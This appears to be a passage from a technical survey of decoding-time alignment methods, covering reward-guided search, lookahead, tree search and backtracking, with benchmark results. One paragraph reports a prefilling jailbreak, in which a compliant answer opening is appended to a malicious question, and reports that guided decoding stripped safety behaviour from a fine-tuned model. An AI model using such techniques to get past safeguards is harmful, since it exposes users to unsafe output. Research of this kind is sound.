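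Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *STARS*, keep the accept-or-reject approach but check the text every M tokens, with M = 15 or 30. All requests in a batch reach the scorer at the same time, so none waits for the longest segment. They also argue that entropy is a poor guide to when text needs checking. A model that confidently invents a citation has low entropy throughout, so CARDS may not check until the citation is complete. With a fixed length, a rejection wastes at most M tokens. The 32-token limit in CARDS provides similar protection, which weakens this argument.

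On 300 HH-RLHF prompts with LLaMA-7B, STARS won 60.2% of comparisons against unguided decoding and CARDS won 64.5%, with GPT-4o as the judge. With Mistral 7B, the figures were 64.5% and 69.8%. The fixed block length in STARS therefore lowered its win rate by about five points. Quamar and colleagues measured speed separately, in batches of 64 requests.

| Method | Win rate against unguided | Tokens lost per rejection | Accepted tokens per second |
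|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 50.0% | | 210.0 |
| CARDS | 51.5% | 45.2 | 120.5 |
| STARS, M = 15 | 51.2% | 15.0 | 185.0 |
| STARS, M = 30 | 50.8% | 30.0 | 195.0 |

STARS with M = 15 produced text 54% faster than CARDS, but neither method clearly improved on unguided decoding in this test. With 300 prompts, a win rate has a sampling error of nearly 3 points. Quamar and colleagues don't explain why these win rates are so much lower than the earlier ones, but a low rejection rate may explain the STARS result. STARS ran at 88% of the unguided speed, so if time is proportional to tokens generated, it rejected at most about one segment in eight. Rejecting so few segments would keep it fast but change the text little. The results don't show that STARS can achieve both the 60.2% win rate and the high speed at once.

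### Value-guided search for long reasoning

The blocks described so far are about a sentence or two long. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, and *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) uses blocks of 4,096 tokens to guide them.

Wang and colleagues first built a dataset of 2.5 million solutions to about 45,000 mathematics problems. For each problem, four DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters wrote 14 solutions in total. The researchers cut each solution at four random points, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model continued from each cut. A scorer of the same size learned to predict whether a completion would be correct, incorrect or unfinished at the length limit. Its score for a prefix is the predicted probability of a correct answer, which is the expected reward when the 1.5-billion-parameter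 model completes the text.

The search works on K partial solutions at once. After each block, it keeps the higher-scoring half and samples two continuations of each. At the end, it takes a weighted vote by adding up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and returning the answer with the highest total. If three solutions with scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give the answer 42 and one with a score of 0.9 gives 17, the vote returns 42, while best-of-n would return 17.

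The table shows average accuracy on four high-school competitions, the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and HMMT. The weighted vote without search uses K complete solutions.

| DeepSeek model | K | Single answer | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Value-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 256 | 19.4% | 39.7% | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| 7B | 128 | 38.2% | 50.5% | | 56.4% |
| 14B | 64 | 49.8% | 59.6% | | 61.0% |

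The preprint's abstract gives a budget of 64 for the 45.7%, but its results table and discussion give 256.

For the smallest model, a plain majority vote accounts for 20.3 points of the improvement over a single answer. Weighting the votes adds 3.5 points, and choosing among blocks during generation adds another 2.5. This last gain is only modestly larger than the reported uncertainties of 1.0 and 1.4 points, but a separate test supports it. When Wang and colleagues selected blocks at random and kept the weighted vote, accuracy was lower at every budget.

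Best-of-n did worse than the weighted vote at every budget tested. Search also brought no comparable benefit when the decoder returned the highest-scoring solution. A single overrated solution can determine the output of best-of-n, but in a vote it has to outweigh all the others. Voting needs answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't work for dialogue or summaries.

On AIME 2024, Wang and colleagues tested a much wider range of block sizes than Mudgal and colleagues did, from 16 tokens to 16,384, the maximum length of a whole solution. Blocks of 4,096 tokens worked best at all three budgets, and accuracy fell as blocks got smaller. Guided solutions averaged 11,219 tokens, so with 4,096-token blocks the scorer intervened only about three times in each.

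Some of the gain may come from finishing more solutions within the length limit. Without guidance, up to half of the 1.5B model's solutions reached that limit, and the scorer counts unfinished solutions as failures. Search therefore favours shorter reasoning, and it cut the average length by 12%.

Wang and colleagues estimate that scoring uses far less than 1% of the resources that generation uses, because the scorer is needed only at the end of a block. That seems too low as a count of operations. To score the last token of a block, the scorer must process every token before it, so a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer does roughly as much arithmetic as the 1.5-billion-parameter model it guides. But the scorer can process a whole block in parallel, while the base model must generate one token at a time, so scoring accounts for a much smaller share of the running time than of the operations.

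## Lookahead and tree search

A decoder that scores each token or block as soon as the base model proposes it relies on scores for unfinished text. Lookahead methods have the language model generate further text before scoring, then keep only the next token. Tree-search methods compare many continuations that branch from one another. Both generate a lot of text that the user never sees, so they need to outperform using the same computation to generate additional complete responses.

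### A choice that needs two steps

Suppose the response so far is "Your story is". The base model gives "promising" and "short" a probability of 0.5 each, and each word can be followed by one of two endings.

| Next word | Score of the unfinished text | Ending | Base probability of the ending | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| promising | 0.8 | but dull | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| promising | 0.8 | but flat | 0.3 | 0.4 |
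| short | 0.4 | and perfect | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| short | 0.4 | and thin | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Greedy guidance picks "promising", after which the reward can't exceed 0.4. A decoder that looks two steps ahead scores the four finished responses and picks "short", which leads to the reward of 0.9.

The mistake comes from the inaccurate score of the unfinished text. With exact values, a single step would have been enough to choose "short", because the expected reward is 0.62 after "short" and 0.33 after "promising". The soft values with λ = 10 give the same order, at 0.85 and 0.34. Lookahead therefore substitutes for an accurate value function. It is most useful when the scorer is much more accurate on finished text than on unfinished text, as ordinary reward models probably are.

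Scoring every possible ending soon takes too much computation, so most methods score only a few. A greedy rollout follows the base model's most probable token at every step. In the table, it continues "promising" with "but dull" (reward 0.3) and "short" with "and perfect" (0.9), so the decoder still picks "short". But if the base model gave "and thin" a probability of 0.6 and "and perfect" 0.4, the rollout after "short" would get a reward of only 0.2, and the decoder would go back to "promising". If the decoder instead averaged the rewards of many sampled rollouts, it would still pick "short", by 0.48 to 0.33.

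### Greedy rollouts in DeAL

DeAL, the 2024 method by Huang and colleagues, uses greedy rollouts. For each token, the decoder does the following:

1. It takes the base model's k most probable next tokens.
2. The base model extends each candidate greedily by up to 32 tokens.
3. The alignment objective h, which can be a reward model or a simple program, rates each extended text.
4. Each candidate z receives the score log π_ref(response so far with z added) + λ · h(extended text).
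5. The decoder keeps the best candidate, discards all the extensions and starts again.

The log-probability in step 4 covers the whole response so far, but the candidates differ only in their last token, so only that token's log-probability affects their ranking. The rule is therefore equivalent to the guidance template, with the rollout's rating as the prefix score. Huang and colleagues describe it as A* search, an algorithm that ranks partial paths by their cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost. A* can return to a path it has set aside, but the decoder in their experiments can't because it keeps only one path.

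If every rollout reaches the end of the response, this rule can't produce a lower-rated response than greedy decoding. The base model's most probable token is always a candidate, and its rollout repeats the continuation selected at the previous step. Any other token has a lower log-probability, so it can be selected only if its rollout has a higher rating. The guarantee fails when the response continues past the rollout's 32 tokens.

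Huang and colleagues first tested objectives that a program can check, on instruction-tuned models from 2023. In one task, the model had to write a sentence containing three to five given keywords. The objective was 1 if the extended text contained all of them and 0 otherwise, with k = 10. DeAL raised the share of sentences with every keyword from 62% to 80% for Falcon 7B, from 71% to 85% for MPT 7B, and from 30% to 51% for Dolly 3B. The prompts asked for the keywords both with and without DeAL. The objective has no effect until at least one of the ten rollouts contains every keyword, because until then all the candidates score 0 and the decoder picks the most probable token.

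In another task, the models had to summarize each of 176 news articles in at most ten words, with k = 5. A human annotator judged whether each summary was faithful to its article.

| Model | Method | Within ten words | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | Instruction in the prompt | 16% | 79% |
| Falcon 7B | DeAL, no instruction | 44% | 48% |
| Falcon 7B | DeAL and instruction | 73% | 72% |
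| MPT 7B | Instruction in the prompt | 3% | 86% |
| MPT 7B | DeAL, no instruction | 53% | 79% |
| MPT 7B | DeAL and instruction | 53% | 86% |

Without the instruction, Falcon met the length limit more often but lost much of its accuracy. Huang and colleagues explain that these models tend to write long summaries, so the five candidates at a step rarely lead to a good short one. Lookahead can find a good path only if it is among the base model's candidates. With the instruction in the prompt, the researchers found no statistically significant loss of quality from adding DeAL.

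### Helpfulness and harmlessness

For less tangible goals, Huang and colleagues trained three small reward models on HH-RLHF: one on the harmlessness data, one on the helpfulness data and one on both. Human annotators judged MPT 7B's responses to prompts from HH-RLHF and from HarmfulQ, which contains only malicious questions.

| Method | Harmless, HarmfulQ | Harmless, HH-RLHF | Helpful, HH-RLHF |
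|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 43% | 40% | 33% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 63% | 43% | 60% |
| Beam search, reranked for harmlessness | 40% | 47% | 53% |
| Beam search, reranked for helpfulness | 37% | 40% | 57% |
| DeAL, harmlessness reward | 100% | 57% | 23% |
| DeAL, helpfulness reward | 20% | 37% | 77% |
| DeAL, joint reward | 100% | 67% | 67% |

Nearly all the percentages Huang and colleagues report are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 prompts per test and a sampling error of up to 9 points. The improvement from 43% to 100% on malicious questions is far too large to be due to chance. The joint reward's 7-point lead over safety instructions on helpfulness may reflect a difference of only two prompts.

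The reranking rows use the same reward models only to choose among finished responses. Huang and colleagues conclude that good candidates are harder to find late in generation. That may be right, but the candidates came from beam search, which keeps the most probable partial responses and tends to produce near-copies of one text. Independent sampling would have given the reward models more varied responses to choose from.

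Adding the two rewards with equal weights gave 77% on HarmfulQ and 48% on helpfulness, both worse than the joint reward model. An operator can adjust the weights without new training, but a very helpful answer to a dangerous question can score high enough on one reward to offset a low score on the other. A reward model trained on both kinds of data can learn which consideration matters for each prompt.

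Lookahead also resisted a simple attack that appends the opening of a compliant answer to a malicious question. With DeAL, 73% of responses were harmless, compared with 20% with safety instructions in the prompt. The instructions compete with the planted opening, while DeAL checks every new token. Huang and colleagues also used DeAL to undo safety behaviour in a fine-tuned Dolly 3B, and succeeded on all four examples they tried.

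"DeAL: Decoding-time Alignment for Large Language Models" also compares DeAL with RLHF on Dolly 3B, using the joint reward for both. RLHF gave 80% harmless and 70% helpful responses, DeAL gave 83% and 53%, and the combination gave 93% and 70%. The two methods were about equally good at preventing harm, but adding DeAL to RLHF did not make responses more helpful.

### Rollouts from an aligned model

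A base model's rollout shows what would happen if guidance stopped after the next token. Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q*, let a model that someone has already tuned with DPO write the rollout instead. The score of a prefix then estimates

V_aligned(prefix) = E[r(x, y) | prefix], with the aligned model completing y

Chakraborty and colleagues present this as an estimate of the optimal value, which they define as the highest expected reward any model could achieve from the prefix. For plain text, the optimal value is the best-completion target, V_best. If the aligned model is the exact RLHF optimum for some weight λ_tune, V_aligned lies between V_ref and V_best.

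It differs from the soft value because it leaves out the KL cost of reaching the better completions, as the second round of iterative value refinement also does.

Transfer Q-star also takes its next-token probabilities from the aligned model. It multiplies them by exp(λ · V_aligned) and renormalizes, which steers the already tuned model further. This guidance would be unnecessary if tuning were perfect and the goal were still the original λ_tune. It helps when tuning fell short or when the operator wants more reward than the tuned model delivers.

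Chakraborty and colleagues bound how far the method's mean reward falls short of the highest reward available. The bound is the KL divergence of the best possible response distribution from the original model, divided by λ_tune, minus a term that grows as guidance moves the tokens away from the aligned model's choices. The shortfall is therefore small if the original model already writes the best responses often, or if the earlier tuning allowed a large departure from the original model.

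For long responses, the bound can be too loose to be informative. The best distribution puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. In the earlier 50-token example for V_best, the first term then allows a shortfall of 3.5 with λ_tune = 10, although the shortfall cannot exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The proof also assumes exact expected values, whereas the published algorithm draws one rollout for each candidate.

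Sometimes the available model was tuned for a reward other than the target. Chakraborty and colleagues correct for this by weighting each rollout in proportion to exp(λ_tune · (r − r_old)), where r is the target reward and r_old is the reward used in tuning. With λ_tune = 1, a completion that the target reward rates two points above the old one counts 7.4 times as much as one that both rewards score equally. The weights correct the average but can't add completions that the tuned model never generates. In the paper's tests, the corrected method scored higher than the other decoders even when the two rewards had clearly different distributions.

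### The gains claimed for Transfer Q-star

The main experiments covered six combinations of models and datasets, with k = 10 and λ = 1. Chakraborty and colleagues report that Transfer Q-star earned up to 1.45 times the average reward of controlled decoding. This ratio depends on where zero is set, and they scale their charts so that the untuned model scores 0 and Transfer Q-star scores 1. If the 1.45 uses that scale, controlled decoding achieved 69% of Transfer Q-star's improvement over the untuned model in that best case.

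The baseline was also only an approximation of Mudgal and colleagues' controlled decoding. The original code was unavailable, so Chakraborty and colleagues used a version without the trained scorer. The result therefore doesn't show whether aligned rollouts beat a well-trained value function.

GPT-4 compared the responses on 300 prompts in each of three set-ups. The percentages count ties in favour of Transfer Q-star.

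| Opponent | Mistral 7B and Zephyr | Pythia 6.9B | OpenChat and Starling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS on the untuned model | 86.67% | 72.00% | 75.34% |
| DPO-tuned model, unguided | 70.67% | 77.34% | 70.00% |
| ARGS on the DPO-tuned model | 68.00% | 71.33% | 74.00% |
| Controlled decoding, approximate | 66.67% | 65.34% | 67.34% |

The most useful comparison for Transfer Q-star is with ARGS on the tuned model, because both methods start from the same probabilities and differ mainly in whether the reward model scores finished text. Transfer Q-star won or tied at least 68% of these comparisons. This supports lookahead, but the size of the advantage is uncertain because the share of ties is unknown.

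The guided model's text scored better but could still be wrong. When asked for the next number after 2, 6, 14, 30 and 62, the model incorrectly explained that each term is three times the one before.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Rollouts use the same amount of computation on every candidate. Monte Carlo tree search, best known from Go programs, explores promising candidates more and returns to the others if the scores of the promising ones fall. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu et al., 2023) applies it to models tuned with PPO. PPO trains a value network to evaluate partial responses, and developers normally discard this network after training. The paper's method, PPO-MCTS, keeps it and uses it to score partial responses during the search.

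The PPO value network suits tree search better than an ordinary reward model because PPO trains it to predict the final reward from prefixes written by the same model that the search will steer. If the developer has kept the network, it needs no separate sampling or training.

Before writing each token, the search runs many simulations, each with four steps:

1. Selection: starting at the current prefix, the search moves down the tree of continuations it has already built. At each branch it picks the token with the highest sum of an average value and an exploration bonus.
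2. Expansion: on reaching a prefix without branches, it adds the language model's likely next tokens as new branches.
3. Evaluation: the value network scores the new prefix, so no rollout is necessary.
4. Backup: the search adds this value to the averages of all the prefixes on the path.

A common form of the selection rule is

Q(z) + c · p(z) · √N / (1 + n(z))

where Q(z) is the average value of earlier simulations through token z, p(z) is the language model's probability for it, N is the number of visits to the prefix and n(z) the number of visits to z. The constant c controls exploration. The bonus is large for tokens that the model finds likely but the search has rarely tried.

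In the story example, suppose c = 1, the starting prefix counts as visited once, and the value network outputs the misleading scores of 0.8 for "promising" and 0.4 for "short". The first simulation reaches "promising" and gets 0.8. The second continues to "but dull" and gets 0.3, which lowers the average for "promising" to 0.55. The exploration bonus now makes "short" the better choice. The third simulation gets 0.4 there, and the fourth continues to "and perfect" and gets 0.9. After six simulations, "short" has four visits and "promising" has two. Evaluating the continuations has corrected the misleading initial ranking, so a decoder that picks the most visited token writes "short".

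Liu and colleagues report that, on four text-generation tasks, PPO-MCTS produced much more preferable text than decoding from the PPO-tuned model alone. A trained policy therefore doesn't use everything its value network has learned. But Qiu and colleagues object that PPO-MCTS ignores efficiency, because it expands the tree token by token and spends more time on backup. *InferenceGuard*, the method in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025), uses beam search and lookahead instead, for scalability.

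### Counting the model calls

The amount of computation a search needs depends on the number of candidates k, the depth of the tree and the length of any rollouts. The table shows the computation for one 128-token response with k = 10. These counts apply when both models cache earlier text, no rollout goes past the 128th token, and the decoder builds a new tree or new rollouts at each step.

| Method | Tokens processed by the language model | Texts scored |
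|---|---|---|
| One-step guidance | 128 | 1,280 |
| Full tree, two tokens deep | 1,408 | 12,800 |
| Full tree, three tokens deep | 14,208 | 128,000 |
| Monte Carlo tree search, 50 simulations per token | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| Best-of-128 | 16,384 | 128 |
| Rollouts of 32 tokens | 35,808 | 1,280 |
| Rollouts to the end | 81,408 | 1,280 |

With ten candidates per token, each additional level of a full tree multiplies the number of scored texts by ten, so exhaustive search is practical only for two or three tokens. The compute needed for rollouts grows in proportion to the number of candidates and the rollout length. If each rollout continues to the end of the response, the total number of generated tokens grows with the square of the response length, so a 256-token response needs four times as many as a 128-token response.

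DeAL's 32-token lookahead would process as much text as 280 complete responses. A fair test would therefore compare it with best-of-280, or with a smaller best-of-n if the rollouts often end early. The scorer must also process the rollouts, which adds little computation for a reward model with 125 million parameters but doubles the total if the scorer is as large as the language model.

Lookahead also increases waiting time. Ten rollouts can run in parallel, but each must generate its 32 tokens one after another before the decoder can add a single token to the response. The whole response takes about 3,700 successive passes, 29 times as many as ordinary decoding. In Monte Carlo tree search, each simulation depends on the results of the one before, so the standard version would need 6,400 successive passes. Best-of-128 needs only 128 if the hardware can generate all the responses at once.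 Huang and colleagues suggest generating the rollouts with a model that needs less compute, but the scores would then reflect how that model finishes the text.

### TreeBoN

TreeBoN, by Qiu and colleagues, avoids these costs by building one tree for the whole response. With their usual settings, it works as follows:

1. The base model starts 128 responses and writes the first quarter of each.
2. A prefix scorer ranks them, and the decoder keeps the best 32.
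3. The base model writes four different continuations of each, which again gives 128 partial responses.
4. The decoder repeats the ranking and branching until the responses are complete, and a reward model picks the winner.

TreeBoN keeps 32 branches after each block, whereas blockwise best-of-K keeps one, so a single bad ranking is less likely to ruin the result. With TreeBoN, the base model generates the same number of tokens as in best-of-128.

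Qiu and colleagues had found that an ordinary reward model's early scores barely predicted its final ones, so they rank prefixes with the implicit score of a DPO-tuned model. They multiply the score of the i-th token by 1/i and add up the results:

score = sum over i of (1/i) · log[π_tuned(token i) / π_ref(token i)]

The weights heavily favour early tokens. In a 192-token response, the first 48 tokens still carry about 80% of the total weight at the last pruning. If two prefixes share their opening, its contribution cancels and the comparison depends on later tokens. If their openings differ, a weak start is hard to make up for.

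The weights made little difference. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, GPT-4 preferred TreeBoN to best-of-128 in 62.1% of cases with these weights and in 61.5% with none, with an error of 2.8 points. Dividing by the untuned model's probabilities was essential. When Qiu and colleagues ranked prefixes by the tuned model's log-probability alone, the win rate fell to 21.7%. That score is highest for the most predictable text, whether or not preference tuning made it more likely.

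### Whether the tree repays its cost

Qiu and colleagues steered an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, using either of two openly available DPO-tuned models as the scorer. The table shows GPT-4 win rates against best-of-128, averaged over four datasets, with 100 prompts each and three runs.

| Maximum length | First DPO scorer | Salesforce's DPO scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 192 tokens | 62.3% | 63.1% |
| 384 tokens | 56.6% | 62.6% |
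| 576 tokens | 52.5% | 59.4% |
| 768 tokens | 49.6% | 56.6% |

TreeBoN's advantage over best-of-n shrinks as responses get longer, and it disappears with the first scorer. This is possibly because each quarter of the response also gets longer, so each pruning decision depends on predicting a longer remainder. The low length limits may also favour TreeBoN by cutting off many of the responses that best-of-n chooses from.

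Results on GSM8K support the second explanation. In one test, Qiu and colleagues generated solutions with the first DPO-tuned model and scored them with a process reward model, which is trained to rate individual reasoning steps. With a limit of 192 tokens, TreeBoN solved 51.0% of the problems and best-of-128 solved 43.7%. With 384 tokens, TreeBoN solved 95.7% and best-of-128 solved 97.3%. The lower limit evidently left many solutions unfinished, and search helped only under that limit.

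Qiu and colleagues also tested the tree and the score separately. They ran the same tree with an ordinary reward model, and they used the DPO-derived score to pick one of 128 complete responses generated without a tree. The win rates are again against ordinary best-of-128, on AlpacaFarm with the first DPO scorer.

| Method | 192 tokens | 384 tokens | 576 tokens | 768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
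| Tree, ordinary reward model | 50.5% | 51.7% | 51.3% | 53.0% |
| No tree, unweighted DPO score | 64.9% | 51.3% | 43.1% | 39.3% |
| No tree, weighted DPO score | 58.5% | 52.2% | 57.5% | 53.2% |
| TreeBoN | 63.6% | 62.2% | 58.2% | 51.3% |

The tree search barely helped with an ordinary reward model. With the DPO-derived score, TreeBoN clearly beat both versions without a tree only at 384 tokens. With Salesforce's scorer, it led at every length, by 2 to 6 points. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the search and the score are both necessary, but the score seems to account for more of the gain.

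TreeBoN looks more attractive with a small compute budget. Starting from 8 initial responses and using 6.3% of best-of-128's computation, it won 54.5% of comparisons with best-of-128, although this is less than two standard errors above an even result. It did about as well against best-of-8, winning 56.4%. GPT-4 apparently rated best-of-8 and best-of-128 about the same, so best-of-128 was little harder to beat than best-of-8.

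Qiu and colleagues also compared TreeBoN with CARDS and speculative rejection at a budget of about 16 complete responses. TreeBoN won 63.2% of comparisons with best-of-16 at 192 tokens and 55.2% at 384, while the other two methods stayed within about one percentage point of 50%. Both of those methods score unfinished text with an ordinary reward model, so TreeBoN's advantage here, too, may come from its better score for such text.

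TreeBoN prunes with the DPO-tuned model and picks the final response with a separate reward model. If all the models are the same size and the reward model reads each final response in full, TreeBoN needs up to 38% more computation than best-of-n. Qiu and colleagues treat the two methods as equal in computation because they count one scorer pass for each generated token in both. TreeBoN also needs memory for a third model. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the DPO-derived score can compare only responses of the same length.

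Later work varies the search effort across the response. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) criticizes TreeBoN, ARGS and DARWIN, another reward-guided tree search, for using the same effort at every level of the tree. Its method, AdaBeam, sets a separate beam width for each block. For example, with a total of 16 partial responses over four blocks, a decoder could keep 8, 4, 2 and 2 instead of 4 at each block. Keeping more in the early blocks should help when the opening decides the outcome, as it often does for a refusal, and hurt when the important choices come late.

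None of these schedules can find a response that the base model never proposes. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses the reward model's gradients, which indicate how changing the text would change its score, to choose extra tokens. It inserts them at a few positions to steer the base model towards better continuations, so the decoder no longer depends only on the base model's candidates.

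## Guidance strength, search width and the loss of fluency

Guided decoding works by changing what the base model writes, and every change can make the text worse. The amount of change depends on the guidance weight λ, the number of candidate tokens k, and the number of blocks or branches the decoder chooses among.

Strong guidance or a wide search can damage the output in three ways. The text can become incoherent or repetitive, like the ARGS reply about winter gloves in which six sentences began "They are also very". Responses to the same prompt can become too similar. The text can also read well but exploit the reward model's errors, for example by arguing fluently for a wrong answer. The guiding reward model can't detect this last problem because it overrates such text, so detection requires a different judge or a task with checkable answers.

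### What each setting does

A score advantage of g points multiplies a token's odds by exp(λ · g). With λ = 1.5, an advantage of 3 points multiplies the odds by about 90, so a token with a base probability of 0.1% can become more likely than one with 8%. With much larger weights, the base probabilities hardly affect which candidate is chosen.

The candidate set limits this effect, because a token outside the k most probable can't appear whatever its score. But k is fixed, while the number of sensible continuations varies. Ten candidates may all make sense after "Your story is", but halfway through a word, one may be sensible and the other nine misspellings. A larger set also tends to include larger scorer errors. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest averages 1.5 standard deviations among 10 candidates and 2.2 among 40. The 30 extra tokens have lower base probabilities,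 though, so they matter mainly when λ is large.

When decoding selects among candidate blocks, the risk of choosing a flawed one grows with both the number of candidates per block and the number of blocks in the response. Suppose one candidate in 100 contains a flaw that the scorer rates above any unflawed text. A four-block response from the unguided base model includes such a flaw about 4% of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring of six candidates for each block raises this to about 21%.

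### How small scorer errors accumulate

With exact soft values, the normalizer at each step cancels the weight from the step before. A learned scorer breaks this cancellation. Let Ŵ(prefix) be the scorer's estimate of W(prefix), the base model's average of exp(λ · r) over completions. Let N̂(prefix) be the average estimate one token later:

N̂(prefix) = sum over z of π_ref(z | prefix) · Ŵ(prefix with z added)

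The decoder gives token z the probability π_ref(z | prefix) · Ŵ(prefix with z added) / N̂(prefix). For a response of three tokens, the guided probability is therefore the base probability times

Ŵ(z₁)/N̂(x) · Ŵ(z₁z₂)/N̂(z₁) · Ŵ(z₁z₂z₃)/N̂(z₁z₂)

If the decoder uses the actual reward for the finished response, this equals

exp(λ · r)/N̂(x) · [Ŵ(z₁)/N̂(z₁)] · [Ŵ(z₁z₂)/N̂(z₁z₂)]

The correct factor is exp(λ · r)/Z(x). Each bracket is a leftover factor that compares the estimate for a prefix with the average estimate one token later. It equals 1 when the estimates are exact. If the leftover factor is 1.01 at each of 200 tokens, the product is 1.01²⁰⁰, or about 7. The decoder then produces that response about seven times too often relative to a response whose leftover factors are all 1.

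This is a worst case, because it assumes every error points in the same direction. If the 1% deviations have random signs, they mostly cancel, and typically combine to a factor of about 1.15 over 200 tokens. An error that multiplies all the estimates by the same amount cancels completely. But one-sided errors are possible. For example, a scorer that overrates every prefix ending in a polite word produces a leftover factor above 1 after each such word, because its estimate falls back one token later.

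Increasing the guidance weight λ makes these errors much worse. If a prefix's estimated soft value is d points too high compared with the estimates one token later, the leftover factor is exp(λ · d). With d = 0.01 at each of 200 tokens, the product of these factors is about 7 for λ = 1 and nearly 500 million for λ = 10.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* proves that errors that look harmless at each step can add up. In its example, the base model picks letters at random from *a*, *b* and *c*, and the target is text without any *c*. The scorer is exact except that it overestimates every prefix ending in *a* by a factor of 1 + ε. For a text of T letters, the total variation distance between the output and the target (the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event) is at least of order ε√T, until it approaches its maximum of 1. With ε = 0.1, the decoder picks *a* 52.4%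 of the time instead of 50%, and the distance over 200 letters is about 0.26. Every text still avoids *c*, so checking the final reward would not reveal the error.

Errors don't accumulate if the scorer is self-consistent, meaning that its estimates are the exact values for some reward, even a wrong one, because all the leftover factors then equal 1. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* uses this result to explain why implicit scores, the log-ratios between a tuned and an untuned model, seem to guide single tokens better than explicit value functions. The explanation is exact only if the untuned model is also the model being steered. In the GPT-2 experiments described earlier, a small model's implicit score steered larger models, so self-consistency held only approximately.

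### Backtracking

An accurate scorer can also fail to guide decoding if it takes each token into account one step late. Suppose the base model generates 0 or 1 with equal probability, the reward is the share of ones, and λ equals the number of tokens. The optimal model generates 1 about 73% of the time. If the scorer ignores the newest token, all candidates at a step get the same score and guidance has no effect. The RLHF objective is then 0.50, compared with an optimum of 0.62. The scorer reflects each choice one token later, when an ordinary decoder can no longer change it.

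The remedy in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* is an algorithm called VGB, which can erase the last token as well as add a new one. At each step, it assigns these weights:

- adding token z has weight π_ref(z | prefix) · Ŵ(prefix with z added)
- erasing the last token has weight Ŵ(prefix)

The decoder then picks one move with probability proportional to its weight. The weights for adding a token sum to N̂(prefix), the average estimate one token later. If the current prefix has an estimate of 8 and that average is 2, the decoder erases the last token with probability 8/(8 + 2), or 80%. If the average is 32, the probability falls to 20%.

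In the long run, the backtracking decoder moves between a prefix and its extension equally often in each direction, at a rate proportional to π_ref(extension) · Ŵ(extension). From a complete response it can only go back to the prefix before it, so the time it spends there is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(λ · r), which is the RLHF optimum. Errors in the intermediate scores affect how long the process takes, but not which complete responses it eventually favours. This guarantee holds only if complete responses are scored with the reward itself. Backtracking can't correct a faulty reward model, because the optimum includes the reward model's mistakes.

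When a backtracking decoder has exact values, N̂ equals Ŵ and it erases tokens as often as it adds them. The number of steps it needs grows with the square of the response length, which is about 40,000 steps for 200 tokens, ignoring constant factors. The simplest version may also stop before the text is finished. Rerunning it until it finishes multiplies the number of steps by the length again, although a modification avoids this.

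These bounds assume that every estimate is within a fixed factor of the truth. If the errors are small only on average over the optimal model's responses, the bound on the number of steps grows with the fifth power of the response length, and the theorem guarantees only that most of the optimal model's responses don't become far less likely than they should be. Accuracy on average over the *base* model's responses isn't enough for any efficient algorithm, which is a theoretical counterpart to the distribution shift discussed earlier.

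The experiments used small models and short texts. In one, Qwen2.5 0.5B had to write 32 tokens of English without the letter "e". The usual method blocks forbidden tokens as they come up, which can leave a sentence with no natural way to continue. GPT-4o-mini judged the backtracking decoder's sentences more coherent over a wide range of settings. In another experiment, the same model wrote Python test cases with a trained scorer. Backtracking reduced the error in the distribution of test-case lengths from 92.2 to 69.8, a difference of about two standard errors. The practical version of VGB stops at the first complete response, which saves time but can bias the output.

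### What happens as the weight rises

Khanov and colleagues varied the weight λ in greedy ARGS on HH-RLHF. The mean reward rose with λ up to a point, then fell. The same reward model guided and graded the text, so exploitation would have kept the reward high and can't explain the fall. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large weight favours short-term rewards. This is consistent with a weakness of using an ordinary reward model to score partial responses, since a token that improves the score of an unfinished text may lead to a worse finished one.

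They also measured coherence as the similarity between embeddings of the prompt and the response. Coherence stayed close to the greedy baseline for λ = 0.5 and λ = 1 and dropped at larger weights. Using 40 candidates instead of 10 made little difference. This measure detects off-topic responses but not repetition, since the repetitive reply about gloves stays on topic.

The next table adds their diversity score (higher means less repetition). The ARGS rows use λ = 1.5.

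| Base model | Decoding | Diversity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, original | Greedy | 0.567 | 0.426 |
| LLaMA-7B, original | Top-k sampling | 0.679 | 0.463 |
| LLaMA-7B, original | ARGS, greedy | 0.611 | 0.456 |
| LLaMA-7B, original | ARGS, sampling | 0.700 | 0.463 |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned | Greedy | 0.619 | 0.544 |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned | Top-k sampling | 0.783 | 0.551 |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned | ARGS, greedy | 0.670 | 0.526 |
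| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned | ARGS, sampling | 0.772 | 0.525 |

At this weight, guidance slightly lowered the coherence of the fine-tuned model's text but not that of the original model's. It also reduced repetition compared with greedy decoding. Moderate guidance therefore did little measurable harm here, though individual failures may not show up in the averages.

Zhou and colleagues varied λ on held-out GSM8K problems, a cleaner test because a maths answer is right or wrong regardless of its score. With expected-reward guidance, the KL divergence climbed steeply, and accuracy eventually fell below that of the unguided model. Soft-value guidance drifted much less from the unguided model and reached higher accuracy at lower divergence.

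The fall in accuracy most likely came from errors in the learned scorer, which a large λ amplified. Targeting expected reward can't by itself explain the fall, because with exact values, expected-reward guidance never does worse than the base model on the RLHF objective, and so its mean reward is never lower.

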